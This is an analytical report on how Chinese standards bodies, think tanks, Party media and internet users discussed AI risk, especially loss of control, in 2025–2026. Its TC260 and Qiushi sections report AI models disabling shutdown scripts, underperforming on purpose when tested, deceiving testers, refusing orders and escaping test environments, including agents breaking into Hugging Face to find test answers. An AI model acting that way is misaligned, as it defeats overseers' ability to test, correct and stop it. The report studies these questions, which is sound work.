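TC260 has revised its account of loss of control more than its account of any other risk. In Version 1.0, it already said it could not rule out a self-aware AI competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario, introduced a governance principle on preventing loss of control, and proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control and required people to keep the final decision.

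Chinese experts who explained version 2.0 to the public treated these changes as important. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that the Framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily. Such commentaries explain and promote an official document, so the experts had reason to stress how much was new.

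In version 3.0, TC260 described much of the same behaviour as something models can already do, and listed it with hallucination among the defects of the models themselves. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's orders. A text box cites industry reports that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, some performed badly on purpose when they noticed a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 named no companies, but the last example resembles a July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, which a Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed to escaped OpenAI agents.

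It is unclear from Xi's speeches whether he worries about AI that resists being switched off. TC260 now plainly counts such resistance as a risk, and concluded that it makes AI harder to operate, interrupt and test reliably.

In the text box, the drafters called loss of control (失控) "unexpected autonomous behaviour" (非预期自主行为), so a search for 失控 would miss it. They used 失控 elsewhere, for a single robot going wrong in a warehouse or on a production line.

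The drafters' decision to list deception and refusal beside hallucination can be read as treating them as engineering faults, which is how Sheehan thinks people in Beijing tend to see such incidents. It can also be read as making them harder to dismiss as speculation. The introduction to the risk list still says that AI may even break away from human control (脱离人类控制) and counts this as a derivative risk, so TC260 has separated the misbehaviour testers have observed from the wider catastrophe some scientists fear.

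The governance principle changed similarly. In version 2.0, it covered loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development. In version 3.0, it keeps the same name but gives the behaviour of AI agents as its example. Humanity's survival appears in the first principle instead, last in a list of things to protect that begins with citizens' rights, the public interest and national security.

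The boldest sentence in 3.0, in the preface, describes AI as already showing a "self-accelerating" (自加速) tendency, as models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It asks whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control (超出人类的预判和掌控), but calls only for attention and vigilance. The year before, TC260 had described a leap in AI only as a possibility. The new wording closely resembles Zheng Nanning's July 2025 warning about self-training AI, but many AI scientists share the idea, so the drafters may not have taken it from him.

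### What the Framework puts first

Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and wondered how the Party ranks them. TC260 grades risk by how AI is used rather than by type of danger, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. A medical system used in thousands of hospitals would presumably get a high grade, whether the worry was leaked records or a wrong diagnosis.

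The clearest ranking in 3.0 is between development and safety. TC260 called promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It called preventing risk the work's starting point and goal, which sounds just as important but gives a regulator less help when the two conflict.

The space given to each subject is a rough guide to the drafters' attention. In the Chinese text, application risks take up about six pages, inherent risks three and derivative risks two. Derivative risks include both AI's effects on society and its possible escape from human control. The appendix on managing agents takes up nine pages. But length can also reflect how much there is to explain, and companies need detailed instructions for products they already sell.

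National interest also affects what counts as a risk. Version 3.0 lists the use of export controls by "certain countries" to cut off chips, software and services, and calls the resulting danger prominent (突出), the adjective it also uses for agents going out of control. Version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, including how easily criminals could train malicious versions. Version 3.0 shifts the balance by first criticising closed models for having opaque rules that are hard for outsiders to audit. It then adds that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that makers can't repair every copy.

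CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) carried a state television report, broadcast three days after the document's release, in which people from two of the drafting bodies described their priorities. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC data centre, wanted better testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies talked about regular testing and about leaving room for companies to make mistakes. Nobody in the report mentioned loss of control. This emphasis may reflect what the producers chose to broadcast, but these are also tasks that an ordinary company can start on now.

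### Asking insiders for a ranking

In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Matt Sheehan asked about a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank a list of risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. He reports that jobs ranked sixth out of seven in 2024 and second in 2026, just behind misinformation and far ahead of every other option.

Catastrophic risk was one of the options, but Sheehan doesn't give its rank for either year. The 2026 results put it third at best, far behind the top two, and in 2024 it could have held any rank except sixth. The results therefore can't show whether concern about catastrophe rose or fell, only that it had not become a leading worry by 2026.

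Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". If a group ranked seven risks at random on both occasions, a given risk would have about a 4 per cent chance (1/7 × 2/7) of coming sixth the first time and in the top two the second time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise of jobs, although a similar jump by any of the other six risks would have looked just as striking. A change in who took part could also explain the rise. With so few people, the middle positions mean very little.

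Other evidence supports the rise in concern about jobs. Several insiders independently told Sheehan that public anger over robotaxis in Wuhan in 2024 had changed official thinking, and TC260 published its blunter sentence on labour between the two surveys. But these sources may overlap, because China's AI policy community is small and the people who answer a foreign researcher's questions may also advise on the Framework.

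Sheehan's question combined two judgements, because people can worry little about a danger if they think it mild or if they think it remote. A state think tank separated them. On 24 November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released a 58-page report that ranked risks by how severe they would be, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China summarises the results:

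| Priority | Example | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Harms already visible in current systems (no cases given) | High | High | Not stated |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High |
| Medium-low | Self-aware AI and loss of control, linked to AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

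CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a research report on AI safety governance, rates the severity of loss of control very high but ranks it below data leaks because CAICT's researchers did not expect it soon. For loss of control, it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report presents itself as an action framework for industry, and a company deciding what to fix this year has good reason to start with leaks.

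Combining the same judgements differently would reverse the order. In an invented example, a data leak that would cost 100 million yuan and has a 90 per cent chance of happening this year has an expected loss of 90 million yuan. A loss-of-control disaster that would cost 10 trillion yuan and has a one-in-a-thousand chance has an expected loss of 10 billion. A planner ranking by expected loss would put loss of control first, even though it would almost certainly not happen that year. CAICT's ranking therefore depends on a choice to favour likely and familiar harms, as well as on its forecast.

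That forecast may not hold. CAICT gave top priority to severe risks that already appear in current systems. Ten months later, TC260 reported models that refused to shut down and broke out of test environments. Those incidents fall far short of a self-aware AI taking control, but by CAICT's criteria, risks of this kind should now rank higher.

A compilation of alarming statements, such as Wasil and Durgin's, can easily miss judgements like CAICT's. Wasil and Durgin's method would have correctly counted CAICT's report as acknowledging loss of control, but would not have recorded that CAICT considered this risk less urgent than chatbots leaking data.

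### How scientists' warnings reach official texts

A Politburo lecture is the most direct way for a scientist to reach China's leaders. Gao Wen gave one in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in April 2025, but neither lecture is public. Gao's paper on the dangers of self-improving AI appeared three years after his lecture, so there is only weak evidence that he warned the leaders about them. Zheng issued a public warning three months after his lecture, which makes it more plausible that he had also warned the leaders privately.

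Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president, lectured at a session in January 2026, two months after his institute published its ranking. Yet the published version of Xi's speech from that session lists "technology out of control" first among three examples of new risks. Xi or his drafters may rank the danger higher than CAICT did, or the order may mean nothing. Yu's own views may also differ from the report's, since he has publicly stressed the danger of AI-assisted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which the report does not discuss.

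The influence of experts in advisory posts is easier to trace. The principle of human control had passed from Xue Lan's expert committee to Xi by 2023. In 2026, TC260 put Xi's wording into its principle on preventing loss of control, next to the Politburo's formula of monitoring, warning and emergency response. Version 3.0 is therefore not fully independent evidence that China's technical community shares Xi's concerns, because it partly repeats his words.

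Expert warnings can also reach a regulator without reaching politicians. In November 2025, a group led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge presented a report on AI safety at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report, by about 40 experts from China and abroad, described risks to strategic stability "and even human survival". It called for consensus on threats to human survival and for international emergency procedures that could suspend dangerous experiments. Zeng has also warned about AI in a People's Daily interview. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and AI Safety in China concluded that experts, not top leaders, were driving the discussion. But Framework 3.0, which the CAC oversaw ten months later, contains catastrophic-risk norms similar to the report's call for consensus.

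The China AI Safety and Development Association gave scientists, companies and officials a shared platform. Its Chinese name calls it a "research network" (研究网络), which fits better than "association" because it has no dedicated staff. Four Turing Award winners, Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson, took part in its July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, and the head of an innovation centre at the state planning agency gave a speech. Yu Xiaohui and representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other bodies also released company safety commitments there. According to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), these added the prevention of risks from the most advanced AI to the December 2024 pledge.

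Scientists' concerns can become company promises through the association, but it may not remain the main route for long. In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Version 3.0 of the Framework supports that prediction, because its principle on international cooperation names the new organisation and not the association.

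Geopolitechs also doubts that scholars have much influence, describing an intense academic debate on AI governance with limited effect on policy and a government that has become more cautious. One example is Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants a national AI law. He also wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of AI systems that might threaten humanity, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou led one of the two groups that drafted model AI laws, but he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law, and the legislature has not treated one as urgent.

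### Experts who stress misuse

Many Chinese experts who take catastrophic risk seriously worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In March 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, six essays on misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal gangs and other non-state groups. One is by Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Tsinghua glossary's broad definition of loss of control. CISS did not choose the subject entirely on its own, because the essays grew out of dialogues in Munich a month earlier with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, where misuse by such groups was on the agenda. Rival governments can also discuss this subject more easily, because neither has to accuse the other.

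Even Andrew Yao, one of the scientists most closely associated with concern about losing control of AI, has signed a statement about misuse. Yao helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes the group's fifth meeting, in London in April 2026. The participants signed a statement warning that, on current trends, non-state actors with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The statement also called on governments to work together against biological misuse.

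Judgements about cyberattacks have changed quickly. In 2025, researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested seven leading models in simulated networks. None got past real defences, and the researchers concluded that models were not yet a significant threat. CAICT's tests of 15 Chinese coding models, released that November, were less reassuring. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the models' outputs could cause real harm without changes. CAICT rated two models high risk and nine medium.

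By September 2026, TC260 had put automated, large-scale cyberattacks first among the new dangers in its preface. Later in the document, it described agents that, while pursuing a legitimate task, form the intention to attack a computer system without being asked and then do so. Such an agent has no obvious place in a ranking that separates misuse from loss of control, because its user asked for nothing wrong.

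## What the Party press and state media say

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. The warning took up one sentence of a long essay, which contained no proposals aimed specifically at this danger. Other prominent articles that year covered foreign propaganda, homework written by chatbots and the case for developing superintelligence more slowly. Officials had to be comfortable with the public reading all these articles, so the articles show how far the Party lets its own outlets go in discussing the gravest risks.

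### One sentence on human survival

On 16 November, Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026), which explains why AI is hard to govern, criticises existing international efforts and recommends remedies. Qing Yuan (青原) is probably a pen name. The byline gives no post or institution, so readers can't tell whether an official, a scholar or a group of editors wrote the essay.

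Qing Yuan warns about AI escaping human control in a paragraph on dangers that spread across borders. The paragraph first covers faked recordings of politicians and doctored historical footage, which stirred public opinion in several countries in 2026, then criminals who used AI to attack city water and power systems, and military systems that leave commanders less time to decide. "Even more alarming" (更令人警惕的是), Qing Yuan writes, the most advanced models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival.

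Qing Yuan states the signs of escape as fact and the rest as possibilities. In English, an intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 as the looser "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than rapid progress. The context favours the stronger meaning, because Qing Yuan says in the paragraph before that advanced AI agents already show signs of "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化) and that traditional assessments can't predict the limits of their abilities.

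The clause about goals, published in a Party journal, plainly describes the alignment problem, which Rebecca Arcesati could not clearly find in Xi Jinping's July speech. But Qing Yuan never uses 失控, the usual term for loss of control.

The recommendations are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to share tools for detecting deepfakes and tracing software flaws, and to use AI to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. Qing Yuan also wants governments to leave industry room to experiment while drawing safety "red lines", but doesn't say where those lines should be. The essay calls for giving developing countries computing power and training, and devotes a paragraph of statistics to them, including a World Bank figure that a few rich countries hold 87 per cent of large models.

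Because rival governments distrust each other, Qing Yuan advises them to begin with less sensitive subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. None of these would do much to address the risk of an AI with goals of its own. The advice is also hard to reconcile with Qing Yuan's complaint that negotiators often take years to agree on one technical standard while the technology advances rapidly. If models are already evading their constraints, governments that leave the hard subjects until last may reach them too late.

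Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development either. The essay ends by comparing AI to a "thousand-li horse", a legendary fast horse, and arguing that people should learn to ride it. Xi had used the same image in Shanghai.

### Whose warning it is

Matt Sheehan's description of the essay as the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet could be accurate even if the essay expresses only the journal's opinion. The essay's passage on laws, monitoring, risk warning, emergency response and human control repeats Xi's July speech almost word for word, but its sentence about human survival has no counterpart in that speech. The closest official precedent for that sentence is the pledge on humanity's survival in the 2025 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Qing Yuan therefore seems to have combined the measures Xi proposed with experts' fears about human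 survival.

The survival sentence was deliberate. On 27 November, Qiushi's website republished the essay's first part under the title *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The web editors cut a quotation from Xi from the introduction but left the survival sentence unchanged. By then, superiors had had eleven days to object to it, and foreign analysts had already drawn attention to it.

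The essay came out three days before Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen, where the two discussed AI, so it could have been meant to prepare the ground. But the timing is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because Qiushi comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month, and any essay on global governance planned for the last issue before the summit would have had the same date.

Two weeks later, an essay in People's Daily, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Accelerate the building of a safe and controllable AI development system"), returned to older language. "Safe and controllable" is one of the leadership's standing requirements for AI. The People's Daily essay (2026) opens by calling safety and controllability an important precondition for AI's "high-quality development", and then quotes Xi's July speech. In December, this was still the approved way to discuss AI risk, rather than Qing Yuan's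 sentence. That sentence would become the Party line only if officials and other newspapers started repeating it.

### Two ideas of human control

The day before Xi's July speech, Qiushi published an essay that, in Arcesati's account, took human control to mean that people should keep their judgement and power as machines become more capable. The danger in that essay is that people will hand over too much, whereas in Qing Yuan's it is that AI will not do what people want. The two dangers can overlap, since people who have stopped thinking for themselves would be less likely to notice an AI misbehaving, but they call for different remedies.

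An article in the overseas edition of People's Daily, a Chinese-language paper for readers abroad, shows how broadly the first idea can be applied. Xi had asked in Shanghai how governance could keep up when technology challenges ethics. Wang Meihua (2026), a reporter for the paper, responded on 24 July with an essay on students who let chatbots write their homework. Wang compares an answer from AI to bread that someone else has chewed, which feeds a person without building strength, and warns that society could end up with many people who know things and few who think. The essay does not discuss AI escaping human control, so it would be a mistake to count every Party article about keeping humans in charge as concern about loss of control.

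Xinhua's explanation of the speech was broader still. In *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability"), published two days after Xi spoke, four Xinhua reporters list risks that arise as machines begin to "think": biased algorithms, "information cocoons" that trap people among opinions they already hold, and misuse of data that violates privacy. They also write about preventing AI from going out of control (失控) and harming human welfare. But under a heading about keeping AI "always under human control", they cite the revised Cybersecurity Law, rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and ethics standards as examples of what China has done.

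Xi very probably used "loss of control" to mean AI that people can no longer direct, but Xinhua's reporters, writing for a mass audience, tied the phrase to familiar harms and existing regulations. They may have misunderstood the phrase, or thought readers would find privacy easier to grasp. Either way, a local official who relied on Xinhua would have read that China was already doing most of what Xi asked.

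On 24 July, Qiushi's website published a commentary on a more concrete example, the mid-July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills and had inferred that the platform might hold the test materials. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI goes out of control?"; Zhong Yan, 2026) compares them to a student who climbs out of an examination hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

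Zhong Yan describes the danger much as Western safety researchers do. The commentary cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and consumes the Earth to do so. It argues that a capable system can cause a disaster without malice, by taking hundreds of small steps that its designers never imagined, even if everything it tells its users is harmless. That last point departs from Chinese chatbot regulation, which has concentrated on the content of models' output. Zhong Yan quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, presents the sceptic Yann LeCun's view, and concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real.

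Zhong Yan writes that Europe regulates AI too strictly, while the United States leaves it to the market and pays too little attention to safety, as the escape shows. The commentary calls for governing AI faster rather than refusing it, and says companies should limit what agents may decide and keep records of what they do.

The July commentary, published on the journal's website, relied on foreign experts and an American accident. Qing Yuan's November essay, which ran in the printed journal, asserts the danger directly and attributes it to advanced models in general. The same two web editors, Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, worked on the July commentary and the republished version of the essay, so some of the journal's interest in the subject may come from a few staff members.

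### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on AI on 13 September in *中国网信*, the internet regulator's magazine. The Chinese business news outlet Caixin (2026) summarised its purpose as carrying out the Five-Year Plan's reforms of the national security system. Chen begins with Xi's thinking. In the blogger David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the first of eight points is AI's strategic importance. The second is the policy for developing AI, with innovation as the driving force and security as the "baseline requirement". Chen discusses AI's dangers after these two points.

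The financial website JRJ (2026) printed the Chinese text of Chen's six risks:

| Chen's order | Area | Examples he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up antagonism |
| 2 | Cyberattack and defence | Models that find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks, endangering critical infrastructure |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies mining data; Chinese users typing sensitive information into foreign AI products |
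| 4 | Unequal technological development | American-style blacklists, technology controls and closed systems |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility, outdated laws |
| 6 | Warfare | AI that merges intelligence and identifies targets in the war on Iran |

In her column for The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke described Chen's top concern as social stability. Chen is more pointed in the original Chinese, where he accuses "hostile forces" of using AI to threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, in other words the Party's hold on power. Thorbecke also presented his second risk mainly as a threat to personal data, but that section is about automated hacking, and Chen covers data under his third heading. He says two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a stage in which AI attacks AI.

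One of the risks high on Chen's list is catastrophic misuse, since a successful attack on a power grid could do mass harm. The list leaves out AI that escapes human control. He comes closest when he says, under his third risk, that outsiders can take remote control of open-source agent tools such as "Lobster", which became popular in China early in 2026, but in that case the danger still comes from a person.

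The order of Chen's September list is not a reliable ranking either. Party doctrine treats political security as the foundation of national security, so an official writing on any security subject would normally begin there. Chen did so in April, in a Qiushi essay on six threats to China as a whole, from foreign-backed subversion to the technology contest between great powers (Trivium China, 2026). AI came up in that essay mainly because of the war on Iran, and the September passage on warfare uses much the same examples. By September he had given AI a six-part list of its own, which is better evidence of growing concern than the order of the items.

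Four days after Chen's essay, his ministry publicised a case of AI misbehaviour. The headline of China News Service's report, *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026), says that AI "hijacked" a website and secretly set up an "underground forum", and it names no human culprit. The headline may exaggerate, but the ministry was evidently willing to let the public hear about AI behaving in ways nobody wanted, a subject its minister had left off his list.

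Chen's six risks and Qing Yuan's essay have more in common than their reputations suggest. Both cover faked media, attacks on infrastructure, AI in war and American export controls, and the essay's account of the dangers differs from the minister's mainly in its sentence on survival. Both also leave out unemployment, which Sheehan's insiders had ranked second among AI risks earlier that year. One explanation is that other ministries are responsible for jobs, which the Five-Year Plan discusses at length. Another is that Party editors do not want to add to public anxiety about jobs, which already worries the leadership. If the second explanation is right, a study of the Party press would underestimate official concern about jobs.

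### A call for a slower pace

In February 2026, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), published a bolder view in an interview by its commentator Peng Fei with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The subject was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng said developers can deal with ordinary problems such as privacy leaks and false information by attacking their own models, repairing them and testing them again. He thought the hardest problem, over the long term, was making a superintelligent system's goals match what humans want.

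Zeng said current methods would probably fail at this. Companies now train models on human feedback, rewarding the answers people prefer, and he doubted this would work on a system that might be self-aware. He thought such a system would be safer if it developed its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than if it only followed values imposed from outside. This unusual position is hard to test because a machine that had learned to imitate empathy could look much like one that had it.

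Zeng called for an international body with the power to act, arguing that one country might build the first superintelligence but could not make it safe for everyone on its own. He ended the interview by saying it was better to slow down slightly and lay firm foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible disaster.

Zeng went further than Qing Yuan did nine months later in being willing to give up some speed. But he spoke as a scientist, and the newspaper did not endorse his proposal. The interview's criticism is also directed abroad. Peng says in a question that some developed countries have their foot flat on the accelerator, and Zeng replies that developed countries with advanced technology have a particular duty not to race ahead without rules. Neither asks whether Chinese companies should slow down, so a Chinese official could agree with both of them without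 changing anything at home.

### Chinese readers and foreign readers

If officials kept their warnings about catastrophe for foreigners, the boldest texts would be in English. Zeng's interview allows a direct comparison because China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, published excerpts as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026). The headline comes from his closing remark, and the introduction mentions an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. The newspaper also added that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". Foreign readers therefore got a stronger message about slowing down, along with a clearer sign that it was one man's opinion.

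China Daily had used similar language a few weeks earlier, in an opinion article of 24 January. In *Governing AI before it governs us*, Jia and Wang (2026) wrote that AI's risks are broader, deeper and harder to contain than those of computers or the internet. That title would appeal to Western readers already worried about runaway AI, but Qing Yuan's sentence about human survival is more explicit, and Qiushi is written for the Party's own officials. Alarming language is therefore not only for foreign readers. Qing Yuan's essay might still be partly meant for them, because its subject is global governance, Qing Yuan uses the danger to argue for cooperation on terms China favours, and Qiushi's editors know that foreign analysts read the journal.

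Chinese coverage of American warnings in September 2026 is more revealing. On 8 September the American outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Global Times covered the story for Chinese readers under a headline about a "doomsday warning". The article's opening, which Cowhig translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), repeats the researchers' concerns without mockery and notes that they did not consider the threat imminent. The day the story spread, the Chinese news site Guancha ran a long, respectful account of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist on losing control of AI.

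Within days the tone had changed. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, the foreign ministry and an English-language Global Times article both dismissed such warnings. The two Global Times articles differed in date as well as language, so they don't show that the paper told Chinese readers to worry and foreign readers to relax. Between the two articles, Amodei had asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which gave Chinese editors a reason to attack him in Chinese or English.

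A fair test would compare Chinese and English articles from the same outlet on the same day, and would need hundreds of them.

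## What online discussion and opinion polls show

Chinese internet users write mostly about how AI affects work, study and the reliability of what they see online. Few discuss whether it could threaten humanity. In opinion polls, Chinese respondents are among the most optimistic in the world about AI, yet about half think it might take their jobs. Posts and polls are only indirect evidence of leaders' priorities, but officials follow public opinion closely. Online anger seems to have changed officials' thinking in a 2024 dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan.

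### Posts on Weibo

The most detailed study of Chinese online discussion of AI covers Weibo, a platform for short public posts similar to X. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) searched for 18 terms related to generative AI and collected 595,403 different posts from January 2023 to the start of September 2024. The researchers, most of them at Peking University, excluded product announcements, tutorials, advertisements and financial news to keep only posts about AI's effects on society.

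To filter the posts, two people first marked 700 of them as relevant or not, with a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.69. The researchers settled the disagreements, enlarged the labelled set to 2,200 posts and trained a classifier on it. The classifier selected 203,657 posts. In a test, 71 per cent of its selections were relevant, and it found about 80 per cent of the relevant posts.

In the second stage, a DeepSeek language model read the selected posts, assigned each post one or more of 12 topics, and classified its attitude as negative, neutral or positive. It rejected about a quarter of the posts, close to the 29 per cent expected from the test, which left 152,485. On 200 posts, the model agreed with human coders on the main topic 88 per cent of the time (kappa 0.87) and on attitude 80 per cent of the time (kappa 0.72). The first filter is the weakest step, because even the two human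 coders sometimes disagreed about whether a post concerned society.

| Topic | Share of posts (a post can have several topics) |
|---|---|
| Work, productivity and industry | 37.3% |
| Imagined futures of humans and AI | 15.1% |
| Content creation and originality | 14.4% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 13.4% |
| Governance and regulation | 11.9% |
| Education and AI literacy | 11.3% |

Attitudes varied greatly by topic. Of the posts about misinformation and deepfakes, 83 per cent were negative, as were about two-thirds of those on fairness and privacy. Most posts about work were neutral, so the number of them does not mean that Weibo users were mainly complaining about lost jobs. Posts that imagined a future with AI had the largest positive share, at 33.8 per cent.

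One of the 12 topics was "long-term and existential risk", so this study is a better test of concern about the gravest dangers than the software-based studies of policy documents, none of which looked for those dangers specifically. Of the posts on this topic, 62.2 per cent were negative. Lai and colleagues do not include it among the six topics they describe as widely discussed, so it presumably appeared in fewer than 11 per cent of posts. The label is also broad enough to cover a worry that children will forget how to think. Only 200 posts were checked by hand across all the topics, so the model's accuracy on this one is uncertain.

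Over the 20 months, the share of posts about work fell by about 8 percentage points, while the share about education rose by almost 7 and the share about emotional relationships with chatbots rose by 4. Attitudes hardly moved once the researchers adjusted for this change in subjects. The share of negative posts rose by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Without the adjustment, a burst of posts about deepfakes in late August 2024 might have been mistaken for the public turning against AI.

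An earlier study did find a change in mood. In *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 145,219 Weibo posts from ChatGPT's release to May 2023 and concluded that attitudes became more positive after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March. But they compared only a few months on either side of one launch, and their search terms concerned education and everyday use, such as homework, cheating and law. The closest term to a general search about danger was "moral ethics", which produced 333 posts, so the results cannot show how many people feared losing control of AI.

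Both studies stop before the most important recent changes in Chinese AI. The later one ends four months before January 2025, when a DeepSeek model persuaded many people in China that their companies could compete with the best in America. Neither covers the rush in 2026 to install OpenClaw, an AI agent that operates a user's computer. Searches for generative AI probably also missed most posts about driverless taxis, although the taxis caused the largest online argument about AI and jobs in that period.

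Researchers use Weibo partly because other platforms are harder to study. Tian and colleagues explain that posts on WeChat Moments reach only a user's contacts, that Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, has mostly female users and relies on images, and that Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, attracts a more specialised audience. Zhihu's audience is more useful for studying how far foreign warnings about AI reach Chinese people who follow the technology.

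### Western warnings with China left out

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict AI far more capable than people within a few years. The sources came from news sites, public WeChat accounts and Zhihu threads. The researcher was then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

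| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources found |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | America should run a crash programme to stay ahead | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks and others) | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and others) | A scenario of an American–Chinese race | Over 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main dangers of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 |

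Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay probably had over a million readers each, and the other two probably had hundreds of thousands. The most popular discussions were on Zhihu, where threads on Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views. These numbers are small for a country with more than a billion internet users, although the readers may include people who build or regulate AI.

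AI Frontiers describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. But 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essays, so most of the coverage was closer to reporting than to agreement. The comments on Zhihu were more divided. In a thread on "AI 2027", some users called the scenario half science fiction or an attempt to influence American policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China as a villain. Others argued about how hard it would be to keep such systems under control, and one user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

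Chinese editors and bloggers mostly removed the politics from the four essays. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, which is central to all four. For Amodei's essay the figure was 18 per cent, even though he describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation but left out the paragraph that names the Party. A recruitment firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

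A summary of "AI 2027" by the WeChat account AI Era (新智元) kept the scenario's warnings about superintelligence but omitted every event involving China, including the theft of an American model by Chinese spies. The headline said superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and reduce people to background characters in a video game, and the timeline ended with humanity having only months left in control of its own future. A post on the developer site Juejin, titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", did retell the events involving China, and had 24 views two weeks later.

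One exception to this pattern was on the video site Bilibili, where an account posted only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. The video stopped before the sections on the race with China and on AI that pursues the wrong goals. The uploader may have been cautious or may have tired of subtitling.

Few state outlets joined the discussion. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site in Shanghai, carried AI Era's summary of "AI 2027" and also covered Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". In May 2026, AI Frontiers found no sign of a single official line and attributed the omissions mainly to self-censorship by writers and editors, or to readers who cared more about technology than about rivalry between states. In September, the foreign ministry and Global Times attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown, so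 editors may now handle his warnings more carefully.

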